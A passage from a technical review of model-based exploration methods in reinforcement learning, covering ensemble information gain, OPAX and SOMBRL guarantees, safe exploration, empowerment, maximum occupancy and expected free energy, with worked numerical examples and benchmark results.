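Conditional Information Gain ranks the new gap above the repeat. Plan2Explore would choose the repeat, because plain disagreement adds up to 8 for the repeat and 6.25 for the new gap.

Without the trace reduction, the determinant of the full covariance scores the repeat higher in this example, at 2.83 to 2.60 after dropping constants. If one of the two networks were the true model, the first step would almost have identified it, and neither second step would add much information. The trace reduction instead treats disagreements in different dimensions as separate gaps in knowledge. This is sensible when a few networks represent a much larger set of possible models, but it is a heuristic, and the final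 objective is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information gain.

### The test on twelve tasks

The twelve tasks in *CIG* are seven environments and noisy versions of five of them. Three environments come from MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes whose layout changes every episode. The other four come from OGBench, a set of simulated robot tasks. Agents saw only images and never received a task reward. The MiniGrid score was the number of episodes in which the agent happened to solve the task, and the OGBench score was the share of places, arrangements or subtasks it had covered.

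In the noisy versions, the agent could trigger random colour changes. In MiniGrid, for instance, dropping an object recoloured the floor or a floating orb and had no other effect. All agents used the same world model, DreamerV2, with 15-step rollouts, and each method had five runs per task. The six comparison methods were Plan2Explore, RND, ICM, APT (which rewards distance from earlier observations), E3B (which rewards features that are new within the current episode) and a combination that multiplied the E3B and Plan2Explore rewards.

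| Environment | Best without added noise | Best with noise |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | CIG, with about ten times Plan2Explore's successes | CIG |
| KeyCorridor | CIG and APT, about equal | CIG |
| ObstructedMaze | APT, with about twice CIG's successes | CIG |
| AntMaze | CIG, closely followed by E3B × Plan2Explore | CIG |
| Cube-Triple | CIG, by the widest margin in OGBench | not tested |
| Puzzle 3×3 | CIG, APT and ICM, about equal | E3B × Plan2Explore |
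| Scene | Plan2Explore and RND, first to full coverage | not tested |

Conditional Information Gain had the highest overall score, and its confidence interval did not overlap with that of any other method. However, APT was far ahead on the clean ObstructedMaze, which seems to conflict with the paper's claim that Conditional Information Gain was in the top group on every task. That maze requires the agent to reach many scattered objects, which suits a method like APT that spreads its visits evenly. On the noisy version, APT's successes fell almost to zero. On the puzzle, APT needed about ten times as many button presses to match the coverage of Conditional Information Gain.

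In the noisy MiniGrid tasks, only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore, the two methods that rely purely on ensembles, solved a meaningful number of episodes. Both used the same five networks, so the difference in their results comes from the reward. The difference was largest where consecutive steps tend to provide the same information, as when a robot is still learning to walk. Correcting for this overlap did not help in Scene, which most methods covered quickly.

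Further runs on AntMaze tested the reward with parts removed. Without the trace reduction, coverage stopped growing early and never recovered. Removing the subtracted term slowed learning, though it remained steady. The noise floor had no clear effect of its own. These results show better coverage in one environment, but none of the scores measures the accuracy of the learned models, which may not have improved as much. The method takes about 10% longer to run than Plan2Explore.

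### When disagreement misleads the agent

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that information gain goes to zero as data accumulate, if the posterior concentrates on the true dynamics. They also give a rate for this decline when the model is a Gaussian process and the dynamics are smooth. At that rate, if the dynamics have about two derivatives, halving the gain takes about eight times as much data with two input variables and about 4,000 times as much with twenty. In their small regression example with an ensemble, the total predicted uncertainty peaked where the noise was strongest, while the estimated information gain stayed low there.

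A handful of networks may not meet the condition in that proof. Ratzlaff, Bai and colleagues (2020) argue in *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration* that random starting weights and resampled data do not necessarily produce draws from the posterior. The five networks in *CIG* do not even use resampled data. Suppose five such networks have seen the same ten presses of Back, six red and four green, and fit them exactly. All five predict green with probability 0.4, so their disagreement is zero, although the standard deviation of a proper posterior is still 0.14.

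Networks can also agree by chance about something none of them has seen. If an untried action has two possible outcomes and each of five networks guesses one at random, all five agree one time in 16. One or two of the corridor's 24 rows would then offer no reward at the start, and an agent that follows disagreement alone would have no reason to test them until further training happened to make the predictions differ. With two networks, this would affect half the rows.

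Plain disagreement still works if an ensemble underestimates all its errors by the same factor, because the ranking of places stays the same. Conditional Information Gain is more sensitive to this underestimation because it compares disagreement with the noise floor. The four-legged robot's model that Singh examined needed a correction factor of 6.6 at one step. If the deviations in the two-step example were too small by that factor, the total reward would be 0.17 for repeating the first gap and 0.14 for probing the new one, so the agent would repeat the first gap, as Plan2Explore does.

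Noise can distract an ensemble too. Plan2Explore covered less of AntMaze when the walls changed colour, although *CIG* describes both ensemble methods as immune to the random colours by construction. In the MountainCar test by Hou and colleagues, random observations reduced the coverage of ensemble disagreement by a third. One likely reason is that each random image is also an input to the next prediction. The networks may agree about the average of what comes next, but each new image is unfamiliar, so they can disagree about what follows it. The lamp does not cause this problem because it has only two colours, which the networks soon learn.

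Because of the drift towards familiar codes that Berger and colleagues found, an agent that plans in latent space would also underestimate how much it could learn in unfamiliar places, which are the places it most needs to visit.

*CIG* has been tested only with short rollouts and five networks. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) points out that information-gain and disagreement bonuses in deep reinforcement learning both lack regret guarantees like those for UCRL2.

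Some researchers have tried to improve the approximate posterior instead of the reward. Ratzlaff and colleagues train a generator that turns random numbers into the weights of a complete network, so the agent can sample any number of models. Training pushes the sampled networks to differ from each other as well as to fit the data, and the agent explored more efficiently than ensemble-based agents on three exploration tasks. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a kernel method applied to random features of the input, which gives the information gain in closed form. The result depends on whether those features can distinguish the states that matter.

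## Planning informative trajectories in continuous physical systems

An agent that controls a drone or a robot arm cannot put the machine directly into any state it chooses. Palafox and colleagues note that research on choosing informative experiments often assumes it can, whereas an agent in a physical system must plan a sequence of controls that takes it through informative states. It has to do this with the same model it is trying to improve. The most informative states are those where the model's predictions are least reliable, so plans tend to go wrong as the agent approaches them.

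This problem is mild in the corridor, where an agent that has tried Forward in a room knows exactly where that action leads. It can be worse when states are continuous, because a push that is slightly too weak can leave a cart on the wrong side of a hill.

### Scoring a whole trajectory

OPAX (Optimistic Active eXploration), which Sukhija and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the dynamics $x_{k+1}=f^*(x_k,u_k)+w_k$ in episodes of $T$ steps. Before each episode, the agent looks for the policy whose trajectory should bring the most information about $f^*$. That quantity is hard to compute, so the agent maximises an upper bound on it:

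$$I\le\frac12\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{j}\log\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2(z_t)}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here $z_t$ combines the state and control at step $t$, $\sigma_j^2$ is the epistemic variance of the model's prediction for component $j$ of the next state, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A step scores highly if the model is uncertain about the next state and the noise is small relative to that uncertainty. With one state component, an epistemic variance 100 times the noise variance gives 2.31 nats, and an epistemic variance equal to the noise variance gives 0.35 nats.

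The logarithm in the OPAX score gives an agent different preferences from one that maximises ensemble disagreement. For example, a very uncertain step might be worth 100 moderately uncertain steps when measured by variance, but fewer than seven under the OPAX score. The OPAX agent would then prefer eight moderately uncertain steps to a single very uncertain one.

Like Plan2Explore's reward, the score is only an upper bound because it doesn't subtract the overlap in information between steps. If the agent visits the first input twice in an episode, the visits add 4.62 nats to the bound, but the two observations together provide only 2.65 nats of information. Palafox and colleagues show that the usual information measure in control, which has the same form, follows from a more general one if the agent assumes, among other things, that its beliefs will stay fixed while it carries out the plan.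 This simplification did little harm in their tests on a linear system, a pendulum and two pursuit games in which the agent had to learn its pursuer's policy. Giving the measure more weight reduced errors in the learned parameters and improved predictions on new data.

### Letting the planner choose the dynamics

To evaluate a policy, the agent has to predict where it leads, and it doesn't know $f^*$. The simplest solution is to plan with the model's mean prediction $\mu$. Sukhija and colleagues object that such plans inherit the model's biases and are provably optimal only for linear systems. OPAX plans with

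$$\hat x_{t+1}=\mu(\hat x_t,u_t)+\beta\,\sigma(\hat x_t,u_t)\,\eta_t+w_t$$

where the planner chooses the control $u_t$ and also, for each component of the state, a number $\eta_t$ between $-1$ and $1$. The multiplier $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence bounds. If the model predicts that a cart will reach 2.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\beta=2$, the planner may assume any position between 1.8 and 2.2. It assumes the one from which the agent could go on to learn the most. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced this device in 2020 in H-UCRL, an algorithm for learning a single task. They called the extra choices hallucinated controls, because the real system has no such controls.

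If the true dynamics lie within the confidence bounds, the plan's predicted score is at least as high as the best policy's real score. The agent's real score can fall below that prediction only to the extent that its real next states differ from the assumed ones, and that difference is at most proportional to $\beta\sigma$. As in the proof for R-max, a plan can therefore fail badly only where it also collects new data.

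The extra choices make planning harder. For a simulated robot arm with 58 state variables and 4 controls, the planner must choose 62 numbers at every step.

### What OPAX guarantees and how it performed

The main convergence result is for Gaussian process models. It assumes that the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, and that $f^*$ is not too irregular for the chosen kernel. After $N$ episodes, take the largest epistemic variance along a trajectory, averaged over the noise. For every policy, this is at most of order

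$$\beta_N\,T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_N}{N}}$$

where $\gamma_N$ is the most information that $N$ episodes could provide about a function under that kernel. For common smooth kernels, $\gamma_N$ grows only like a power of $\log N$, so the uncertainty tends to zero at every state and control that the agent can reach within $T$ steps. Leaving aside the slow growth of $\beta_N$ and $\gamma_N$, halving the bound takes four times as many episodes, and keeping it the same for episodes twice as long takes eight times as many.

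If the noise is not Gaussian but has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the proof gives a factor of $\beta_N^T$ instead of $\beta_N$. With $\beta_N=2$ and $T=50$ steps, this factor exceeds $10^{15}$. The agent still learns the dynamics eventually, but the bound is too loose to give a useful estimate of when.

Sukhija and colleagues compared OPAX with random controls and with two agents that sought the same information. One of these agents planned with the mean prediction, and the other planned with predictions from randomly chosen members of an ensemble. On a simulated pendulum, random controls reduced the model's uncertainty more slowly than the other three methods. Those three did about equally well with Gaussian processes, and OPAX did slightly better than the other two with ensembles.

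They then used the learned models for eight tasks on five simulated systems. The models from random exploration did much worse than the others and never solved MountainCar, where a weak car must climb out of a valley. OPAX matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained on. On tasks it had not trained on, H-UCRL did far worse than all the information-seeking agents, probably because it had explored only what its own task required. On the 58-variable robot arm, which had to pick up and place blocks, throw them and flip them, OPAX did about as well as the best of the other methods over three runs.

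These experiments are good evidence that seeking information helps, but only weak evidence that the optimistic planner does, because planning with the mean prediction did nearly as well on most tasks.

### SOMBRL and optimism without the search

Two years later, Sukhija and colleagues proved that the simpler planner in SOMBRL is enough. Under the mean prediction, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(x_t,u_t)+\lambda_n\,\|\sigma_n(x_t,u_t)\|\Big]$$

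where $r$ is the task reward, $\sigma_n$ the epistemic standard deviation in episode $n$, and $\lambda_n$ the weight on exploration.

This is still a form of optimism. Let $\Sigma$ be the total epistemic standard deviation that a policy encounters in an episode. If $\lambda_n$ is large enough, then by a version of the simulation lemma, the policy's return under the mean prediction differs from its true return by at most $\lambda_n\Sigma$. Adding $\lambda_n\Sigma$ therefore gives a value at least as high as the true return, without any search for favourable dynamics. The agent misses at most $(2\lambda_n+\lambda_n^2)\Sigma$ of reward in an episode, with $\Sigma$ measured along its real trajectory, so it can lose much reward only in episodes that also give it informative data.

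The bonus has to be a standard deviation rather than an information gain. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* explains why for visit counts. As the visit count $n$ grows, the possible error in a value shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ while information gain shrinks as $1/n$, so a bonus based on information gain eventually becomes too small to cover the error.

For Gaussian processes, the total regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma_N$ measures the difficulty of learning the dynamics in the same way as $\gamma_N$. The bound has the same form in three settings:

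- In episodes of fixed length, it is worse by a factor of $\sqrt{\Gamma_N}$ than the best earlier bound, which belongs to an algorithm that is much harder to run.
- With discounted rewards, the episodes must gradually lengthen, in proportion to $\log n$.
- In a single run without resets, $N$ counts steps, and the agent replans only when the uncertainty it has met since its last update passes a threshold.

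When the noise is not exactly Gaussian, SOMBRL avoids the factor of $\Gamma_N^T$ found in earlier bounds. But its $\lambda_n$ then contains a constant raised to the power $T-1$, so long episodes remain a problem in systems that amplify small differences.

The proof also applies when there is no task reward, so OPAX's hallucinated controls are unnecessary. A wrong prediction can mislead an agent that seeks uncertainty only where the model is uncertain, which is where the agent is trying to go. A policy's total uncertainty under the mean prediction is within a factor of $1+\lambda_n$ of its total under the true dynamics, so the policy with the highest predicted total collects at least $1/(1+\lambda_n)^2$ of the uncertainty that the best policy would.

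### Benchmarks, a real car and computing time

With Gaussian processes, SOMBRL did better than H-UCRL on the pendulum and MountainCar. Sukhija and colleagues suspect that H-UCRL's planner often fails to find the best solution to its larger optimization problem.

For harder tasks, they added the bonus to existing algorithms and estimated uncertainty from ensemble disagreement. In tasks with physical states and rare rewards, the agent with the bonus succeeded where agents without it failed. The method also scaled to a simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 controls, where adding hallucinated controls would bring the total number of controls to 88.

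With image observations, the bonus made little difference to DreamerV3 on most tasks. It helped in the Atari game Venture, where plain DreamerV3 never scored, and in two control tasks with a penalty for large actions. Without the bonus, the agent learned from the penalty to make only small movements before it had found the reward. On two other control tasks, plain DreamerV3 learned faster, probably because the bonus was larger than those tasks needed.

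The hardware test used a radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking space and received a reward only near the target. The version without the bonus learned the manoeuvre in one of five attempts and learned to stay still in the other four. In simulation, with a reward that guided the car throughout the manoeuvre, the versions with and without the bonus did equally well.

The experiments did not use the $\lambda_n$ from the proof, so the results support the form of the bonus more than the guarantee. An automatic rule adjusted $\lambda_n$ in most of the neural-network tests, and on the car $\lambda_n$ fell steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first ten episodes.

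Sukhija and colleagues also measured training times:

| Test | Compared with | Time without SOMBRL | Time with SOMBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, Gaussian process | H-UCRL | 90 min | 30 min |
| MountainCar, Gaussian process | H-UCRL | 31.5 min | 13.8 min |
| Physical states, per 100,000 steps | Same algorithm, one network, no bonus | 9.6 min | 13.7 min |
| Images, per 100,000 steps | DreamerV3 | 42.2 min | 46.3 min |

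SOMBRL took between a third and a half as long as H-UCRL. Adding its bonus increased the smaller neural method's time by 43%, mostly because it required training five networks instead of one, and increased DreamerV3's time by 10%.

### How far ahead to plan

OPAX and SOMBRL usually plan over a whole episode. *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Arbelaiz, Arora and Pillow, 2026) tests how much plan length matters in a single run without resets. The simulated system has two state variables and two wells, which are stable points at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ with a ridge between them. Without control, the state stays near one well for a long time, so the agent keeps collecting similar data. The agent has one control, between $-3$ and $3$, which pushes only the second variable.

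The agent's model is a weighted sum of 75 fixed random features, so the posterior over the weights has an exact formula. The agent seeks information about the model's predictions across a chosen region of states and controls, rather than about the weights themselves, because some weights may hardly affect those predictions. For each candidate plan, it calculates the uncertainty that would remain after all the plan's observations. Unlike the OPAX score, this calculation accounts for overlap between the information gained at different steps.

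At every step, the agent tests 200 control sequences in 100 simulated futures each. It keeps the best 25 and generates new sequences similar to those, repeating the process for seven rounds in total. It then applies only the first control of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. This takes 140,000 simulated futures per real step, or 35 million for a 25-second experiment of 250 steps.

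Arbelaiz and colleagues compared plans of 2, 5, 10 and 15 steps over 20 runs each. Longer plans generally reduced uncertainty faster, and fewer runs ended with high uncertainty. The layout of the wells may explain this. Without noise, and with both of the system's shape constants set to 1, a steady push at full strength takes about 13 steps to move the state from the bottom of the left well to a point where it will slide into the right one. Only the 15-step plans can include this whole crossing. Shorter plans can still lead to a crossing, but only if the states on the way up look informative enough in themselves.

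The other comparison was with controls that ignored what the agent had learned: no push at all, white noise (an independent random push at each step), pink noise (random pushes that vary more slowly) and a sine wave. All but the first used as much power as the information-seeking agent. The agent did much better than white noise, whose pushes mostly cancel out before the state reaches the ridge. Pink noise did best of these controls because it often pushes in one direction long enough for the state to cross the ridge.

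The model's error against the true dynamics fell along with its uncertainty, so the drop in uncertainty was not just overconfidence. But the result comes from one small system, with a known noise level and a state that the agent could observe exactly. Pink noise also needs no planning, so it is a sensible first choice when computation is limited.

### Staying safe while learning

A drone that flies towards uncertain states may crash, and neither OPAX nor SOMBRL has a rule to prevent this. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, confine exploration to controls that are very likely to be safe. Their agent starts with at least one control known to be safe. After trying a control several times, it updates three estimates: how the state evolves, the probability of being in the safe region at each moment, and the probability of ending where a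 reset is possible.

The agent may try a new control only if

$$\hat s-\beta\sigma\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

at every moment up to the end of the run, where $\hat s$ is the estimated probability of being safe, $\sigma$ the uncertainty, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted risk. The reset probability must pass a similar test. Among the permitted controls and times, the agent picks the most uncertain, and it stops when none has an uncertainty above a chosen limit. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, a control with an estimated safety of 0.97 passes if $\sigma$ is 0.05 but fails if $\sigma$ is 0.1.

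If the dynamics are smooth and the agent knows a limit on how irregular the safety and reset probabilities can be, then with high probability every control it selects meets both requirements. The safety requirement applies to each moment separately, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the chance of leaving the safe region at some point during a run can be higher than 10%. The proof requires on the order of $N^3$ repetitions per control for $N$ rounds of exploration. Ignoring constants, that would be a billion repetitions per control for the 1,000 rounds in the experiment, which estimated probabilities from 200 simulated runs.

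Stricter limits slow learning because the agent needs more precise estimates before it may proceed. Suppose a control's true and estimated safety are both 0.92. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the agent may try it when $\beta\sigma$ is below 0.22, but with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\beta\sigma$ must be below 0.02. If uncertainty shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the stricter limit requires about 120 times as much data from similar controls. Where safety is close to the limit, exploration can stop altogether.

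The experiment simulated a vehicle in a square region with a patch of strong random disturbance. Brogat-Motte and colleagues then compared predicted and true safety probabilities for 1,000 controls:

| Permitted risk $\varepsilon$ | Mean squared error in predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.701 |
| 0.3 | 0.522 |
| 0.5 | 0.374 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

An error of 0.7 is very large for a probability, but it probably comes mostly from controls that the agent was never allowed to approach. Far from its data, this kind of model predicts a safety near zero, so it treats unfamiliar controls as dangerous. For three controls that the strictest agent had identified as safe, its predicted trajectories closely matched the real ones.

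Many machines cannot return to a starting state after every trial. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) describe a method that doesn't need such resets. Each plan must obey the safety constraints and end in a known safe set under every plausible model, and it must reach an informative state under at least one. The agent then gets useful data either by reaching that state or by observing how the real trajectory differs from that model's prediction. It must always be able to get back to the safe set, but it doesn't have to go there before it plans again. With high probability, the agent stays safe throughout and learns the dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time, although noise limits how small that tolerance can be. Prajapat and colleagues demonstrated the method on car racing and drone flight.

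*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) prepares a backup policy in advance, which takes over whenever the agent proposes an unsafe action. The agent broke no safety constraints in the tests. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses neural ensembles to avoid the computation that Gaussian processes require, and accepts a plan only if every network predicts that it is safe. This check gives less protection if all the networks make the same mistake.

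An agent that never takes an unsafe action can miss safe behaviour. Suppose a robot can clear a gap with a full-speed jump but falls in if it jumps any slower. Standing still is also safe, but the robot cannot safely work up from there to the full-speed jump by gradually trying faster ones. Prajapat and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones.

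## Empowerment, maximum occupancy and expected free energy under a learned model

An agent that seeks information uses its transition model to find where the model is incomplete. Some other intrinsic objectives use the model to score states by what the agent could do from them. Researchers often group these objectives with curiosity because they need no task reward. But computing them requires transition probabilities, which the agent can only estimate while it explores.

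### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, define it as the most information that the agent's choice of action can carry about the state that follows:

$$C(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(S';A\mid s)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big]$$

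Here $a$ can be a single action or a sequence of $n$ actions. The first entropy is high when the agent can reach many different states, and the second is low when each action has a predictable result. An empowerment of 3 bits means the agent can bring about the equivalent of eight distinct outcomes.

Maximizing over action probabilities matters when many actions do the same thing. If 99 of 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another, choosing evenly among the actions gives only 0.08 bits of mutual information between action and outcome. The empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent can make the two outcomes equally likely. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best probabilities by starting with equal ones and multiplying each by $e^d$, where $d$ is the KL divergence, in nats, between that action's outcomes and the average outcome. It then rescales the probabilities to add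 up to 1 and repeats. The computation grows with the square of the number of action sequences. With five actions, there are 125 sequences of three steps and nearly ten million of ten steps.

When the dynamics are known, an agent that moves to the most empowered state within reach can seem to have a goal. Jung and colleagues simulated such an agent controlling a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one push. The agent swung the pendulum up and balanced it, almost exactly as an optimal controller for that task would. They point out that the two would behave differently if the task had another target. For example, an agent that maximises empowerment would never hold the pendulum at a slant.

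In the corridor, Forward and Back never lead to the same state, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit everywhere. Because Back works from any room, an agent can reach $n+1$ different states in $n$ steps from any starting point, for $n$ up to ten. Ten-step empowerment is therefore 3.46 bits in every state, and it gives even an agent with a perfect model no reason to prefer one state to another.

### The maximum occupancy principle

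Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act so as to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible. Each step earns $-\ln(\pi^\alpha p^\beta)$, where $\pi$ is the probability of the action, $p$ the probability of the transition, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Unlikely actions with unlikely results earn the most. On average, the reward is the entropy of the agent's actions plus the weighted entropy of the next state, which gives the Bellman equation

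$$V_\pi(s)=\alpha H(A\mid s)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_\pi(s')\Big]$$

with entropies in nats. They prove that entropy is the only smooth measure that gives more credit to less likely paths and adds up over the steps of a path. The best policy chooses each action with probability

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')}{\alpha}\Big)$$

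The agent can make an action very unlikely but never rules it out. Death has zero value because it leaves only one action with one result, so the agent avoids death without any reward for surviving. In a simulated world of four rooms with food in each, an agent with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ visited all four rooms and went straight to food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source.

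In the corridor, which has no food or danger, the principle works against exploration. With both weights equal to 1, every state has the same value, so only the entropy of the next state distinguishes the two actions. That entropy is $\ln 2$ for Back and zero for Forward, so the agent chooses Back over Forward at a ratio of 2 to 1. The average number of steps to room $k$ follows $E_k=3E_{k-1}+3$. Reaching room 10 therefore takes an average of 88,572 steps, about 43 times as many as with $\beta=0$, when the agent acts at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a negative $\beta$ would roughly approximate empowerment. With $\beta=-1$, the agent chooses Forward two times in three and reaches room 10 after about 170 steps on average.

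The discount factor has no effect on these figures because all the values are equal. It mattered when Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that moves there had random results. A larger $\beta$ drew the agent into that room, but a larger $\gamma$ kept it out, since an agent that cannot control its movements may fail to reach food later.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues would not regard the corridor as a counterexample, because they offer occupancy as a theory of behaviour that applies equally when the agent already knows its world. Their theory predicts that behaviour stays variable after learning ends, whereas most theories based on reward predict that it becomes regular. They cite adult songbirds, whose songs vary more when they sing alone than during courtship. They also distinguish their aim from gathering data for later tasks. An agent could therefore follow the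 principle perfectly and still have an incomplete model.

### When the probabilities are estimates

Suppose an agent enters the corridor with a table that contains one fictitious observation of each of the twelve states for every action. In a room where it has tried neither action, it makes the same prediction for both, so the estimated empowerment is zero although the true value is 1 bit. The estimate rises to 0.02 bits after the agent has tried each action once and to about 0.29 bits after ten tries of each. Estimated empowerment is therefore highest in the rooms the agent knows best, which gives an agent that maximises it an incentive to stay there.

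The estimated entropy of the next state has the opposite effect. For Forward in a new room, it is 3.58 bits before the first try, 2.73 after ten tries and 0.80 after a hundred. This entropy is the agent's expected surprisal, so occupancy with a positive $\beta$ includes a prediction-error reward. If the agent knows Back perfectly in some room but has never tried Forward there, and we ignore differences in later value, the weights are 12 for Forward and 2 for Back, so the agent chooses Forward six times in seven. This bonus is temporary, because Forward's weight falls towards 1 as the agent learns where it leads, while Back's weight stays at 2.

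Jung and colleagues dealt with the low estimates by adding optimism. Their agent learned the pendulum's dynamics online with Gaussian processes. For each action, it predicted the next state and computed an empowerment $c$ there. It then raised this score according to the uncertainty $u$ of the prediction:

$$\tilde c=c+\frac{u-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\,\big(\ln N-c\big)$$

With $N$ action sequences, the maximum empowerment of any state is $\ln N$, which is 4.83 nats for $N=125$. If $c=3$, the action scores 3 when the prediction is certain, 4.83 when the prediction is as uncertain as possible, and 3.91 halfway between. The agent took the action with the highest score and retrained its model every ten steps.

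The empowered agent's behaviour became steady after three episodes of 500 steps. R-max needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely a grid divided the possible states, although its final behaviour was somewhat better by the cost function it was minimising. The empowered agent was faster partly because its Gaussian processes generalised between nearby states, while R-max had to visit every cell of its grid. It was also faster because it stopped exploring once its predictions were good in the states it visited, which were only part of the state space. Exploring this way suits the task of balancing a pendulum, but it does not produce a model that is accurate everywhere.

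Maximum occupancy has been tested less with unknown dynamics. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that started with no information about how its body moved. It learned to walk, and sometimes jumped and spun, while a robot rewarded for staying alive hardly moved. But the main experiment used $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, which leaves only the entropy of the robot's actions. The robot can compute this entropy from its policy, and a standard algorithm trained it without a transition model. The experiment shows that the principle can work with a complicated body, but does not test the transition-entropy term under a learned model.

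They acknowledge that a full account of learning is still missing, and suggest estimating the transition probabilities from counts or pseudo-counts. They also point out that the entropy per step has a known maximum, so an agent could start optimistically, with all its values at the upper limit. In the corridor with $\gamma=0.9$ and both weights equal to 1, that limit is $\ln 24/(1-0.9)=31.8$, while the true value of every state is 11.0. The agent would overestimate the value of rooms it had not yet tried, as an R-max agent does.

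### Expected free energy

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that originated in neuroscience. An agent of this kind has preferences, which it expresses as a probability distribution $P(o)$ over observations, and it chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, breaks this quantity into a term for preferences and a term for information about hidden states. When the agent must also learn the transition probabilities $\theta$, a third term covers them. For one future step,

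$$G=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(o)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[D(Q(s'\mid o)\,\|\,Q(s'))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[D(Q(\theta\mid s',o)\,\|\,Q(\theta))\big]$$

where $Q$ stands for the agent's beliefs under the policy. A policy has a low $G$ if it should lead to preferred observations, reveal the hidden state and improve the transition model. The last term is the expected information gain about the parameters that Lindley proposed.

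The term for hidden states is useful when the agent cannot see everything. For example, a robot that is unsure where it is may do well to look at a landmark first. If the agent sees the state directly, however, each observation removes all its uncertainty about that state, so the term equals the entropy of its prediction. In the corridor, this brings back the noisy-television problem, because the agent scores 1 bit from the lamp every time it presses Back, forever. If the agent has no preferences and knows that only two states can follow each action, the term for transition probabilities adds only 0.28 bits to an untried Forward move, which is too little to keep it away from the lamp for long. Removing the term for hidden states leaves an ordinary information-gain agent.

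Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared occupancy, expected free energy and empowerment in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The agents knew the transition probabilities, including how often food appeared and disappeared. The one thing they had to infer was whether each source currently held food, which they could see for certain only when standing on it. The version of expected free energy tested had no term for learning transitions. The results therefore don't show which objective would lead an agent to learn a better model.

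The active inference agent tended to settle at one of the two food sources, where it could both eat and reduce its uncertainty. The occupancy agent kept moving between them. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote adjusted the randomness of the active inference policy so that both agents lived about equally long, the occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps and the active inference agent made 3.8. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source. It looked only five steps ahead, and the sources were eight steps apart.

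The active inference agent's behaviour also depended on its penalty for dying. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set this penalty to 100, although the agent's stated preferences implied about 1,382. At the higher value, the agent lived longer and covered even less of the grid, so their choice of 100 did not cause the difference in range. They also expect an active inference agent to travel more widely if uncertainty is spread throughout its world.

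### Adding information gain to empowerment

Adding empowerment to information gain rewards an agent for both control and knowledge. Mantiuk and colleagues tried this sum in the grid world where their information-gain agent kept sliding from the ice into the lava. Each reward was tested in five runs of 10,000 steps. An empowerment agent with the same kind of count table stayed in its starting state and never died. An agent given the summed reward explored most of the world and avoided the ice once it had learned that moves there were unpredictable. It made more discoveries per death than an agent with either reward alone.

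The sum works because the two rewards are poor guides in different states. Estimated empowerment is low in unfamiliar states, where information gain is high. On the ice, information gain stays high but empowerment is low. The total is highest where the agent could still learn something and its actions have reliable effects.

With DreamerV3 and partial images, the benefit was smaller. The empowerment agent explored its starting room but did not get through the narrow exit. Mantiuk and colleagues then trained agents on intrinsic rewards in four kinds of world and tested them on tasks in new layouts. Training on novelty and information gain led to better results in predictable worlds, while training on empowerment led to better results in random ones. Combinations generally worked at least as well as either reward alone.

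The information-gain agent with DreamerV3 still sought out randomness, such as walls that moved unpredictably. Mantiuk and colleagues describe this as a confusion between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty that arises in practice, but their formula makes it likely from the outset. The formula compares the dynamics predictor's distribution over codes before the agent sees an image with the encoder's distribution afterward. This measures information about the current state, like the hidden-state term of expected free energy, so the agent would earn about 1 bit each time it pressed a lamp, even if the predictor were perfect. An ensemble of predictors would have been a better test of whether information gain and empowerment complement each other in a learned world model.

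### Empowerment without a transition model

Two studies from October 2026 estimate empowerment without computing it from transition probabilities. They replace action sequences with skills, which are policies $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ that behave differently for each label $z$. Empowerment is then the maximum mutual information between the label and a future state the agent reaches by following the skill. Because an agent following a skill can react to what happens along the way, this definition suits long horizons better than one based on fixed action sequences.

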